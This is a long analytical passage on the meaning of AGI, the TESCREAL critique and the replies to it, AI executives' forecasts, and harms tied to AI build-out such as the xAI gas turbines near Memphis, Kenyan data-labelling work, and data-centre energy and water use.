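Irving's comparison is therefore slightly too generous, because it assumes that everyone had the same goal. Some wanted a machine that does what people can do, some wanted one that could take over people's jobs, and others wanted one that thinks. When all three were far off, work towards one looked like work towards the others, so researchers could use the same word for them without much confusion. The word is still meaningful, but anyone who announces that AGI has arrived has to say which meaning they have in mind so that others can check the claim.

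The critics have a stronger case about what the word "AGI" can be used for. A research goal can have vague boundaries, but a contract that ties payments to reaching it needs an exact test. OpenAI and Microsoft tried a definition, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates. Their experience shows that "AGI" was too vague to decide when payments should stop, though it could still be clear enough to guide research.

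Irving's view also implies that agreement should grow as systems move further past the disputed region. Suppose a system outperforms experts in nearly every field, works unsupervised for months and learns new jobs as fast as a person. If people who judge by performance still can't agree on whether it is AGI, it will be much harder to explain their disagreement by saying the system is a borderline case.

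## Gebru and Torres's argument that AGI is a utopian project

Most of the people arguing over whether AGI has arrived take it for granted that AGI is worth building. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres asked why anyone should think so. Gebru studies bias in algorithms, and Torres once belonged to one of the movements they now criticise. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024, they trace the drive to build AGI to a family of utopian movements with roots in eugenics. Their argument has six steps:

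1. Engineers test a system for safety by checking how well it does a defined job. AGI has no defined job, so nobody can test it properly.
2. Many organisations nevertheless treat AGI as an obvious goal, so something else must explain why they want it.
3. The explanation is a bundle of seven overlapping movements, which supplied AGI companies with founders, money and a vision of the future.
4. These movements descend from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
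5. Eugenicists' attitudes to race, class, sex and disability are still common among people trying to build AGI. Their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and they use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid scrutiny.
6. Researchers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

Someone could accept what Gebru and Torres say about testing without believing anything about eugenics.

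### Testing a machine with no fixed job

Gebru and Torres contrast AGI with systems that have specific applications in their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints. A program that detects one crop disease can make only two kinds of error, missing the disease or reporting it in a healthy plant, and farmers can count how often each happens. Nobody can list all the ways a program could fail if it is supposed to do anything. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online summary of the paper, gives their example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers and solve maths problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

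Such systems are a problem more because their uses are unlimited than because they are undefined. Hendrycks and colleagues have defined AGI fairly precisely, but people could still use a machine that met their definition in ways no tester had thought of. Medical exams also test only a sample of what a new doctor might face, and hospitals then supervise the beginner. Testers can check a general AI system for particular dangers, such as helping a thief break into a bank's network, but they can't certify that it is safe in every use.

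That is a good reason for caution, but people also have ordinary motives for building AGI. A machine that did most paid work would earn its owner a great deal of money, and Newell and Simon pursued a general problem solver out of scientific curiosity three decades before anyone organised a modern transhumanist movement. Gebru and Torres therefore have to show that the movements had an effect that money and curiosity would not have had on their own.

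### The seven movements

Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, that the acronym began as a way to save space. Listing each person's beliefs and affiliations had made the paper unmanageable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, helped found longtermism and had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists.

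| Movement | Central idea | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon bring a rupture in human history | Ray Kurzweil |
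| Cosmism | Our descendants should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI above all | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

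Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism its "galaxy brain", because longtermism joins the other ideas into a single view of what the future should be like. Torres worries most about longtermism's arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support 10^58 digital people. If so, an action that lowered the risk of human extinction by one part in 10^50 would save 100 million lives on average. By that reasoning, almost any harm to people alive today could be justified.

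### Eugenics, intelligence tests and transhumanism

Eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, had argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their abilities and that well-chosen marriages could produce a highly gifted race. He also wrote a utopian novel in which people must pass mental tests before they may have children. California sterilised people by force from 1909 to 1979, and according to Globaia, Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template.

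Eugenicists used intelligence tests to decide who was unfit. Alfred Binet designed the first modern test in Paris in 1905 to find children who needed extra help at school, and he rejected the idea that intelligence is fixed. American psychologists such as Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman adapted his test and used the scores to label people "feeble-minded". Institutions then cited such labels as grounds for sterilisation.

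The biologist Julian Huxley connects transhumanism to eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself", and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments tried to change a population over generations by controlling breeding. In the second, which began with the genetic engineering of the 1970s, individuals would choose to enhance themselves or their children. Gebru told Truthdig that she had expected the link between eugenics and AGI to be indirect, and was surprised to find a direct one in Goertzel's wish to create "transhuman AGI".

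Gebru and Torres have solid evidence that some prominent people in these movements held ugly views. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of the messages, for which he apologised in 2023. In a 2002 paper, he listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, among the possible threats to humanity's future. Globaia also describes PELTIV, a metric the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people partly by IQ. People with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only those with an IQ above 120 could gain them. People who worked on AI got the highest value, while those who worked on poverty or climate change got a low one.

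PELTIV is the most telling of these examples because it shows an organisation sorting people by IQ, as Galton wanted, though for a job rather than for parenthood. The mailing list shows only what some individuals thought thirty years ago.

### Whether a bad origin makes a bad goal

Even a complete history of AGI's links to eugenics would not settle whether AGI is worth building. Galton also invented the statistical idea of correlation, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, worked out the formula for it that scientists still use. Researchers who look for racial bias in algorithms rely on these methods, which work regardless of what their users think of eugenics.

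Binet meant his intelligence test to help children, but eugenicists used it to justify sterilising people. The test's origin didn't determine how people used it, so people won't necessarily misuse something just because it has a bad origin.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, also traces the ancestry of Gebru and Torres's own ideas, linking their language about millennial hopes to theological arguments over determinism and Christian prophecy in the first half of the twentieth century. Even if that history is accurate, it would not make them wrong, and the same standard should apply to the people they criticise.

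Gebru and Torres's account of AGI's origins is also incomplete. Torres told Truthdig that Goertzel "christened" the term AGI in 2007, but Mark Gubrud had used it ten years earlier in a warning against an arms race. The aim is older still and goes back to the Dartmouth proposal and I. J. Good. Gebru said that people have found eugenicist undertones in the work of some of the Dartmouth generation too, but that falls well short of showing that eugenics motivated them.

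The first version of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, took its definition of intelligence from a 1997 editorial that defended many of the claims in *The Bell Curve*, a book notorious for its chapters on race and IQ. That origin is a good reason to check the definition for hidden assumptions about which people are superior, but whether it contains any depends on its content. The definition lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and it doesn't mention race.

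### Founders, funders and the rest of the industry

The strongest part of the case is the history of the first AGI companies. Globaia collects the payments that Gebru and Torres cite:

| Organisation | Founded | Money with links to the movements |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | 2000 | More than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel |
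| DeepMind | 2010 | Early investment from Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn |
| OpenAI | 2015 | $1 billion pledged by Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others; $30 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Anthropic | 2021 | $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, out of $704 million raised in about a year |

Demis Hassabis approached Thiel for money at Thiel's mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference about the coming intelligence explosion. Few ordinary investors would have listened to him then. Gebru recalls that people who worried about superintelligence were on the fringe, and that many in the field laughed at Musk's warnings. Some of the best evidence for the thesis comes from Altman, who wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision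 to start OpenAI.

The movements probably explain why AGI companies existed as early as they did, but they explain much less about why the industry is so large now. John Cadbury, a Quaker who opposed alcohol, started selling drinking chocolate in Birmingham in the 1820s partly as an alternative to it. His religion helps explain why he went into the business, but not why supermarkets sell chocolate today. OpenAI's chatbot reached 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft then reportedly invested $10 billion in the company, over three hundred times Open Philanthropy's grant. The hope of profit explains that investment well enough.

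Even the early payments are hard to classify. Gebru told Truthdig that Anthropic got hundreds of millions of dollars "from Effective Altruism". Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous donor, but his companies bought shares in Anthropic. After the companies collapsed, administrators sold those shares for more than twice what they had cost, so the purchase could have been both an act of faith and a good investment.

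Gebru and Torres attribute the ideology to the people who set the goals for AGI and provide the money. They don't claim that everyone who works on AGI shares it, as Jaiswal (2025) makes clear in a research summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Two surveys suggest that they were right to limit their claim. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a 2025 report. About 77 per cent thought it more important to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue AGI directly. Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about ideas from the literature on AI risk, and only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to seek power. Anyone who had read much Bostrom or Yudkowsky would know the phrase. Neither survey can show what the few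 people who run the leading companies believe.

Galactica is a further difficulty for this argument. Meta built it while its chief AI scientist was Yann LeCun, who rejects the concept of general intelligence and has mocked fears of extinction. If a company with leaders like him produced one of the paper's main examples of an untestable system, the seven movements can't be necessary for the harm. Ordinary competition seems to be enough, so a critic who wants to prevent such harm would do better to change companies' incentives than their philosophy. The harms Gebru and Torres describe, from badly paid data work to data centres' energy use, would also be just as real if every executive had purely commercial motives.

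### One movement or several?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that something connects these people, and compares them to American politicians. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, even though the parties seem to agree on very little. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of sick children. But they similarly share the assumptions that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars.

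Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a creed. Some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and others give part of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Brennan also finds cosmism and Extropianism almost indistinguishable, which suggests the list of seven is partly arbitrary.

Torres answers the point about Yudkowsky and Andreessen in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which traces "boosters" and "doomers" to common origins. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that the two groups picture much the same paradise but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru and Torres think both the promise of paradise and the fear of doom help to justify building AGI, the first as the reward and the second as a reason to trust only the right people with the work. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which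 applies their thesis to racism in AI safety, adds that the fear of apocalypse has spurred members of the bundle to develop AGI first.

This describes OpenAI and Anthropic well, since both companies' founders gave the danger of AGI as a reason to build it themselves. It doesn't describe Yudkowsky, who started an institute to create a superintelligence and now wants governments to prevent anyone from creating one. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. If a movement includes both the people racing to build AGI and the people most determined to stop them, belonging to it doesn't show which side a person is on. To explain the race, a critic has to look at something narrower, such as the belief that dangerous AGI is coming anyway and that one's own company should therefore build it first.

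James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, went further than Brennan. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse the critics of imagining a reactionary plot by a Silicon Valley elite and of treating a complicated set of philosophies as one. Both discussed the essay with a sympathetic host in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They are socialists of a sort and want the left to have its own hopeful vision of technology. They have some historical support, because the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal, who both became Marxists, were writing about redesigning human beings in the 1920s.

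The charge of conspiracy thinking is unfair to much of the paper. Conspirators act in secret, whereas Gebru and Torres rely on published books, public grants and ticketed conferences. Several people on their list did belong to four or five of the seven movements. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that a label can make a loose network seem to act with one purpose. Torres has since moved further towards presenting the network as unified. The 2024 paper describes a bundle of ideologies, but in a later reference article, in *TESCREAL*, Torres refers to a "movement" that dates from the early 1990s and to "TESCREALism", which some of the most powerful people in technology have embraced.

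### Sacrificing the present

Torres's most serious accusation is that longtermists would neglect or harm people alive today for the sake of a future paradise. Brennan replies that people who fear AI rarely argue from tiny probabilities, because they think the danger is large and close. Someone who believes AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive expects 800 million deaths on average, which is reason enough to act without counting future people. Brennan adds that philosophers in these movements generally treat the tiny-probability arguments as paradoxes to solve, and that large donors fund work to help both present and future people.

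Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, such as how soon dangerous AI will come, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". One of Brennan's examples shows that this is too strong. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Given this estimate, Brennan writes, people who aren't longtermists should perhaps give climate change a little more priority, but longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. The probability is the same for both groups, so the difference in how much to sacrifice comes entirely from philosophy.

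Much of Brennan's essay attacks Torres's politics. Torres has called for slowing or stopping technological innovation, and Brennan points out that only half of children used to reach fifteen, compared with 96 per cent now. This is a strong objection to ending innovation, but it doesn't answer the charge that AGI is a utopian project, because Torres's politics and AGI could both be utopian. Brennan also says little about Gebru's argument that nobody can properly test a system with unlimited uses.

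### The builders' own promises

Reading what the builders of AGI promise is a more direct way to judge whether it is a utopian project. To show that it is, a critic has to find an ideal future, a present harm that is excused by the promise of that future, and a belief that would persist after any failure.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described his hopes for AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem about a world in which machines have freed people from labour. Amodei avoids the term "AGI" and writes of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at once. He predicts that such systems would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. This could defeat nearly all infectious diseases,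 eliminate most cancer, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

This is an ideal future, but Amodei hedges it more than most utopians do. He says intelligence alone can't speed everything up, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run. He is less confident that AI will reduce poverty than that it will cure diseases, and he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. He also calls it dangerous to see "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms", which is close to what Torres says.

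*The Compulsory Imaginary (2026)*, a critical study of how AI executives write, finds a sense of inevitability in Amodei's essay and one by Altman. Altman presents history as a series of ages leading to an Intelligence Age, so AGI looks like the next stage of civilisation rather than the result of recent investment decisions. This reading is fair, and it matters because nobody seems responsible for the costs of something inevitable. The criticism of Amodei is less fair. *The Compulsory Imaginary* quotes his remark that AI would speed humanity towards where it "was already headed", but he was writing about democracy and the rule of law, and he introduced the remark with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

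Altman's promises are bolder. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. Gebru and Torres quote a larger promise of his, "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* reports that at the launch of the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank told President Trump to expect AGI before his term ended. Son said superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never expected to solve, and he called it "the beginning of our golden age".

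| Promise | Due | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021: programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice | 2026 | Chatbots do both, but people dispute whether they think |
| Amodei, 2024: powerful AI could arrive | As early as 2026, or much later | Only if it arrives, because there is no last date |
| Amodei, 2024: most cancer eliminated | Five to ten years after powerful AI | Yes, once people agree that the clock has started |
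| Son, 2025: AGI | January 2029 | Only with an agreed definition |
| Altman: unlimited intelligence and energy | End of the decade | Yes, and it can't literally come true |
| Altman, 2024: superintelligence | About 2030 to 2033, if "a few" means two or three; he allowed that it might take longer | Only with an agreed definition |

The medical promises are the easiest to check, because cancer registries will record whether deaths have fallen. The dates for AGI and superintelligence are the hardest, because a speaker can choose the definition afterwards. In these essays, neither Amodei nor Altman names a result that would make him give up, but in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) Altman expected some smaller steps first, including systems that find new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. If such steps don't happen on time and nobody revises the larger forecast,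 the case for calling the project utopian will get stronger.

These essays offer less evidence that the promise excuses present harm. Amodei doesn't ask anyone to put up with a particular harm. Altman comes closer when he warns that without enough energy and chips, people will fight wars over AI and only the rich will benefit from it, which turns the promise into an argument for building more data centres. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper's page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, mocks the seven-trillion-dollar price he supposedly named.

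Other people have openly used the promise as an excuse. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen calls preventing AI that would have saved lives a form of murder. Both men use benefits that nobody has received yet as a reason to dismiss present objections, which is what the charge of utopianism describes. Fear of doom can have the same effect. When someone asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". But Tegmark's institute organised a call to pause the largest AI experiments, so he was not excusing the companies.

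By these tests, Schmidt and Andreessen are more utopian than Amodei, although he runs a company that is trying to build AGI and they don't. The charge of utopianism fits particular arguments better than the industry as a whole.

### Critics who leave out eugenics

Some critics reach much the same conclusion as Gebru and Torres without tracing the intellectual history of AGI's proponents. Olson (2025), in *Tech Giants, Stop Trying To Build Godlike AI*, calls Altman's and Hassabis's reasons for building AGI "utopian" because they expected it to create financial abundance. Hanna, in *The Myth of AGI*, argues that the promise of AGI helped to motivate both Stargate and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

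The Vatican's objection is theological. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments issued in January 2025, warns people against turning to AI for the meaning they should seek in God. It calls substituting a human product for God idolatry, and says that people who do this are really worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. Someone who doesn't believe in God can accept part of this, because a person who expects a machine to give life a purpose may well be disappointed even if the machine cures cancer. But the warning is about what people hope for from AI, and it gives no reason to refuse a cure for cancer.

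Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, tests the promises against physics in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls the shared outlook of technology billionaires an "ideology of technological salvation". He says it appeals to them because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, promises endless growth for their companies, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. He argues that Kurzweil's forecasts rely on exponential trends that must end, just as transistors must stop shrinking as they approach the size of atoms.

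Becker is right that growth in energy use cannot continue forever. If people used 2.3 per cent more energy every year, their use would grow about tenfold each century, and they would need the Sun's entire output in less than 1,400 years. This defeats the Extropian dream of boundless expansion, whatever its relation to eugenics. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower aim of building a machine that is better than people at most mental work. A human brain runs on about twenty watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb, so physical limits on energy easily allow a machine that thinks as well as a person, or better.

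## The social costs attributed to the pursuit of AGI

Companies have to pay for chips and power stations years before anyone knows whether AGI will repay the investment, so they raise the money on the promise that it will. Sociologists of expectations study technologies at this stage. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) suggest setting aside whether a forecast will come true and asking what people use it for now, such as raising money, coordinating work and managing uncertainty. Their main case was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in people, one of several medical fields in which hopes of a revolution had alternated with disappointment while few products reached patients.

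Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers came to treat his forecast as a timetable because each expected its rivals to meet it, and for decades they met it. So a promise that attracts money before there are results can still come true, and the promise itself may help make that happen.

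### From promise to construction

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), follows this pattern. In April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within about two years. In May the company raised $6 billion. In June, in what Fortune (2025) calls a surprise announcement, the Memphis chamber of commerce said xAI would build a supercomputer in the city. The machine, Colossus, started running in September. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a second site, Colossus 2, had roughly 770,000 chips and needed nearly a gigawatt of power. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

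The order of events doesn't prove that the promise caused the spending, since xAI also had a chatbot to sell. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave better evidence in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence was the greater risk. He was treating the promise of superintelligence as a requirement to spend, as van Lente describes. The backers of Stargate made the same kind of bet when they announced $500 billion of data centres.

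Power companies and gas suppliers then respond to the data centres' demand for electricity. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that American data centres used about 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5 to 15.3 per cent by 2030. In the first half of 2026, the gas-fired capacity that developers planned specifically for data centres nearly doubled, to 189 gigawatts. Developers will not build all of it, but the plans already affect decisions about pipelines and turbine factories.

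### Bender and Hanna on accountability

In *The Myth of AGI*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the promise of AGI also helps companies avoid accountability. In their view, it makes a program that predicts words look like an answer to problems that need money and staff. California's governor, for example, suggested that AI could help solve homelessness. They also call it "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" and make goods almost free, while Sam Altman has proposed giving everyone a share of computing power. Bender and Hanna advise people who hear such talk to ask which social problems the speaker wants to hide rather than solve.

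Their description of chatbots as proficient at one thing understates the abilities of systems that can work on software for hours. Their point about homelessness is still sound, because a chatbot might help a social worker fill in forms but can't supply houses. They don't show how often talk of AGI, as opposed to ordinary lobbying, gets a company out of an obligation, which would require looking at particular cases.

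### The turbines near Memphis

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so xAI powered its first Memphis site partly with gas turbines. It ran as many as 35, which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The nearby neighbourhoods are mostly Black and poor, and already had severe industrial pollution.

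Researchers disagree about how much the first site polluted the air. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* (The Conversation), a University of Memphis team put the company's reported emissions into a standard model and calculated that fine particles would increase by about 1 per cent, in an area already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in particles, and two days of sampling in June 2025 broadly matched the model. But a critic told MLK50 (2025), a Memphis news organisation, that the wind had been blowing the wrong way during the city's two-day test. University of Tennessee researchers analysed satellite data for TIME and found that nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3 per cent on average, while its peaks close to the site had risen by 79 per cent. Both teams could be right, because they emphasised different pollutants,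 and a plume that passes over a street for a few hours can raise the peak a great deal without changing the average much.

The evidence for the second site is much stronger. By August 2026, it had 69 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the Tennessee border. Qiang and colleagues measured how far nitrogen dioxide levels near the turbines exceeded those in the surrounding area, then compared this excess with the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, the excess grew by an amount equal to about half the earlier concentration near the turbines. None of the 655 other urban locations they examined showed such an unusual increase. The extra pollution drifted with the wind and grew as turbines arrived. The two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it.

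About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. About 76 per cent are Black, and 27 per cent live below the poverty line. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that has recently been active is 25 kilometres away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year. They estimated the turbines' emissions, modelled how the gases turn into fine particles as they drift, and applied a known relationship between particles and death rates, so the deaths can't be traced to particular people. Using a more recent study of that relationship raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths a year. Both figures leave out childhood asthma, ozone and particles emitted directly by the turbines.

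The emissions are in dispute. Qiang and colleagues put them at 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, using the list of turbines and the known emission rates of each model. Gauld and colleagues estimated 870 kilograms an hour from satellite images. That figure includes an upward correction, because their method had underestimated emissions from seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure implies about 18 deaths a year. But it would mean that turbines without a modern catalyst emit at least twice as much per unit of electricity as Qiang and colleagues assumed, and direct tests of similar turbines elsewhere support the lower rate. A monitor on the turbines would settle the question, but Mississippi doesn't require one on the temporary fleet.

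The same electricity from the grid would also have caused deaths, so not all of these are additional. For nitrogen oxides alone, the turbines do 3.6 times as much damage per unit of electricity as grid power. Once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the two do about equal damage, because coal plants still supply some of the grid. Cleaner turbines are a more useful comparison. Only 14 of the 69 turbines have the catalyst, and fitting it to the rest would prevent about 88 per cent of the estimated deaths.

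Mississippi's rules make the catalyst appear to cost more than it is worth. They allow a turbine to stay at a site for about a year as "temporary" equipment, and over one year a catalyst on a new turbine prevents damage worth less than a fifth of its cost. But the turbine may operate for thirty years at a series of sites, and over that period the benefit is about one and a half times the cost. If Mississippi counts only damage to its own residents, the benefit is less than a third of the cost even over thirty years, because more than 80 per cent of the deaths occur in other states.

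### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 for running a power plant without air permits. Mississippi's regulator had told the company it didn't need them because the turbines, which sit on trailers, were "temporary" and "mobile". In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling xAI's data centre "a matter of paramount national security". Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the suit.

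On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's own attempt to have the case dismissed, and held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's clean air plan. She has not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut off, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, and the NAACP's emission figures remain allegations. The state regulator told reporters that the ruling doesn't bind it. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that in the same week the regulator released details of penalties against the company for starting construction nearby without permits to control polluted rainwater. Setty (2026) reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that on 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal.

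This case gives Bender and Hanna's argument only limited support. xAI avoided a permit because its equipment was described as "temporary" and "mobile", a justification that an aluminium smelter could have used equally well. The national security justification is closer to their argument, but the government cited the military's use of existing AI tools, not a future AGI.

If xAI had wanted only profitable narrow products, it would probably not have needed a gigawatt of power so quickly. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a narrow system, on 128 processor cores in less than two weeks. But narrow products can also use a lot of electricity. The American government estimated that Bitcoin mining, which is unrelated to AGI, used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023.

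### Data workers in Kenya

In late 2021 and early 2022, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, read descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse and sorted them into categories. OpenAI used the results to stop its chatbot from producing similar text. "We were dealing with serious trauma," one of the workers, Richard Mathenge, told TIME. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that they earned less than $2 an hour, and the Columbia Journalism Review gives the range as $1.32 to $2. OpenAI was paying Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, so the contract could have supported higher wages.

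The best-known court cases involve a different kind of work, moderating Facebook posts. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had done this work for Sama in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and about 185 other moderators sued in 2023. They describe watching videos of murder and child abuse for hours with too little counselling. A Kenyan psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, assessed 144 of them for the case and diagnosed them all with post-traumatic stress disorder, mostly severe. This is serious evidence of suffering, but it can't show how common such injuries are among moderators in general, because people who have been badly hurt are more likely to sue.

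Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). The claim about wages could be true even if the pay was very low by American standards. The claim about mental health support is harder to reconcile with the workers' accounts, and a court will have to decide whom to believe.

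Four years on, no court has decided the former Facebook moderators' claim against Meta for $1.6 billion in compensation. Settlement talks failed in 2023. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial in Kenya even though it had no office there and used a contractor, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The victory that allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* reported in April 2026 was only an order for a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The case was before the labour court again on 19 October, as Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* reports.

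The Facebook moderators would have suffered the same injuries without the pursuit of AGI, since a social network has to remove such videos. The work for OpenAI is more closely connected to that aim. The company wanted its models to handle almost any subject, so it trained them on large amounts of internet text, which includes a great deal of abuse. A firm building a chatbot only to answer questions about train times could have used cleaner text. But a firm building a narrow filter for abusive comments would have needed much the same labels as OpenAI, and could have paid just as badly for them.

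Ending the work also harms the people who do it. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta cancelled a large contract. Some critics want better pay and counselling for the workers, while others want the industry to shrink, and the workers may well prefer the first.

### Electricity and water

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the global total, according to the International Energy Agency. This powered films, email and online banking as well as AI. The agency expected data centres' electricity use to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Although their share of global electricity is small, data centres can place a large burden on one town, as they do in Southaven.

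Estimates of water use are easier to get wrong. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires that take land, labour and resources from poorer countries. As one example, she wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. In November 2025 Andy Masley, a blogger, noticed that this figure implied each resident used only about a cupful of water a day. The calculation had confused litres with cubic metres, which made the residents' consumption look a thousand times too small. Hao acknowledged and corrected the mistake.

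With the units corrected, the data centre's maximum water use would have been about the same as the residents' total, not a thousand times as much. Masley added that data centres normally use much less than their permitted maximum. Even so, doubling a district's water demand during a drought is serious, and residents had good reason to oppose the plan without the larger figure. A Chilean court partly reversed the project's approval in 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

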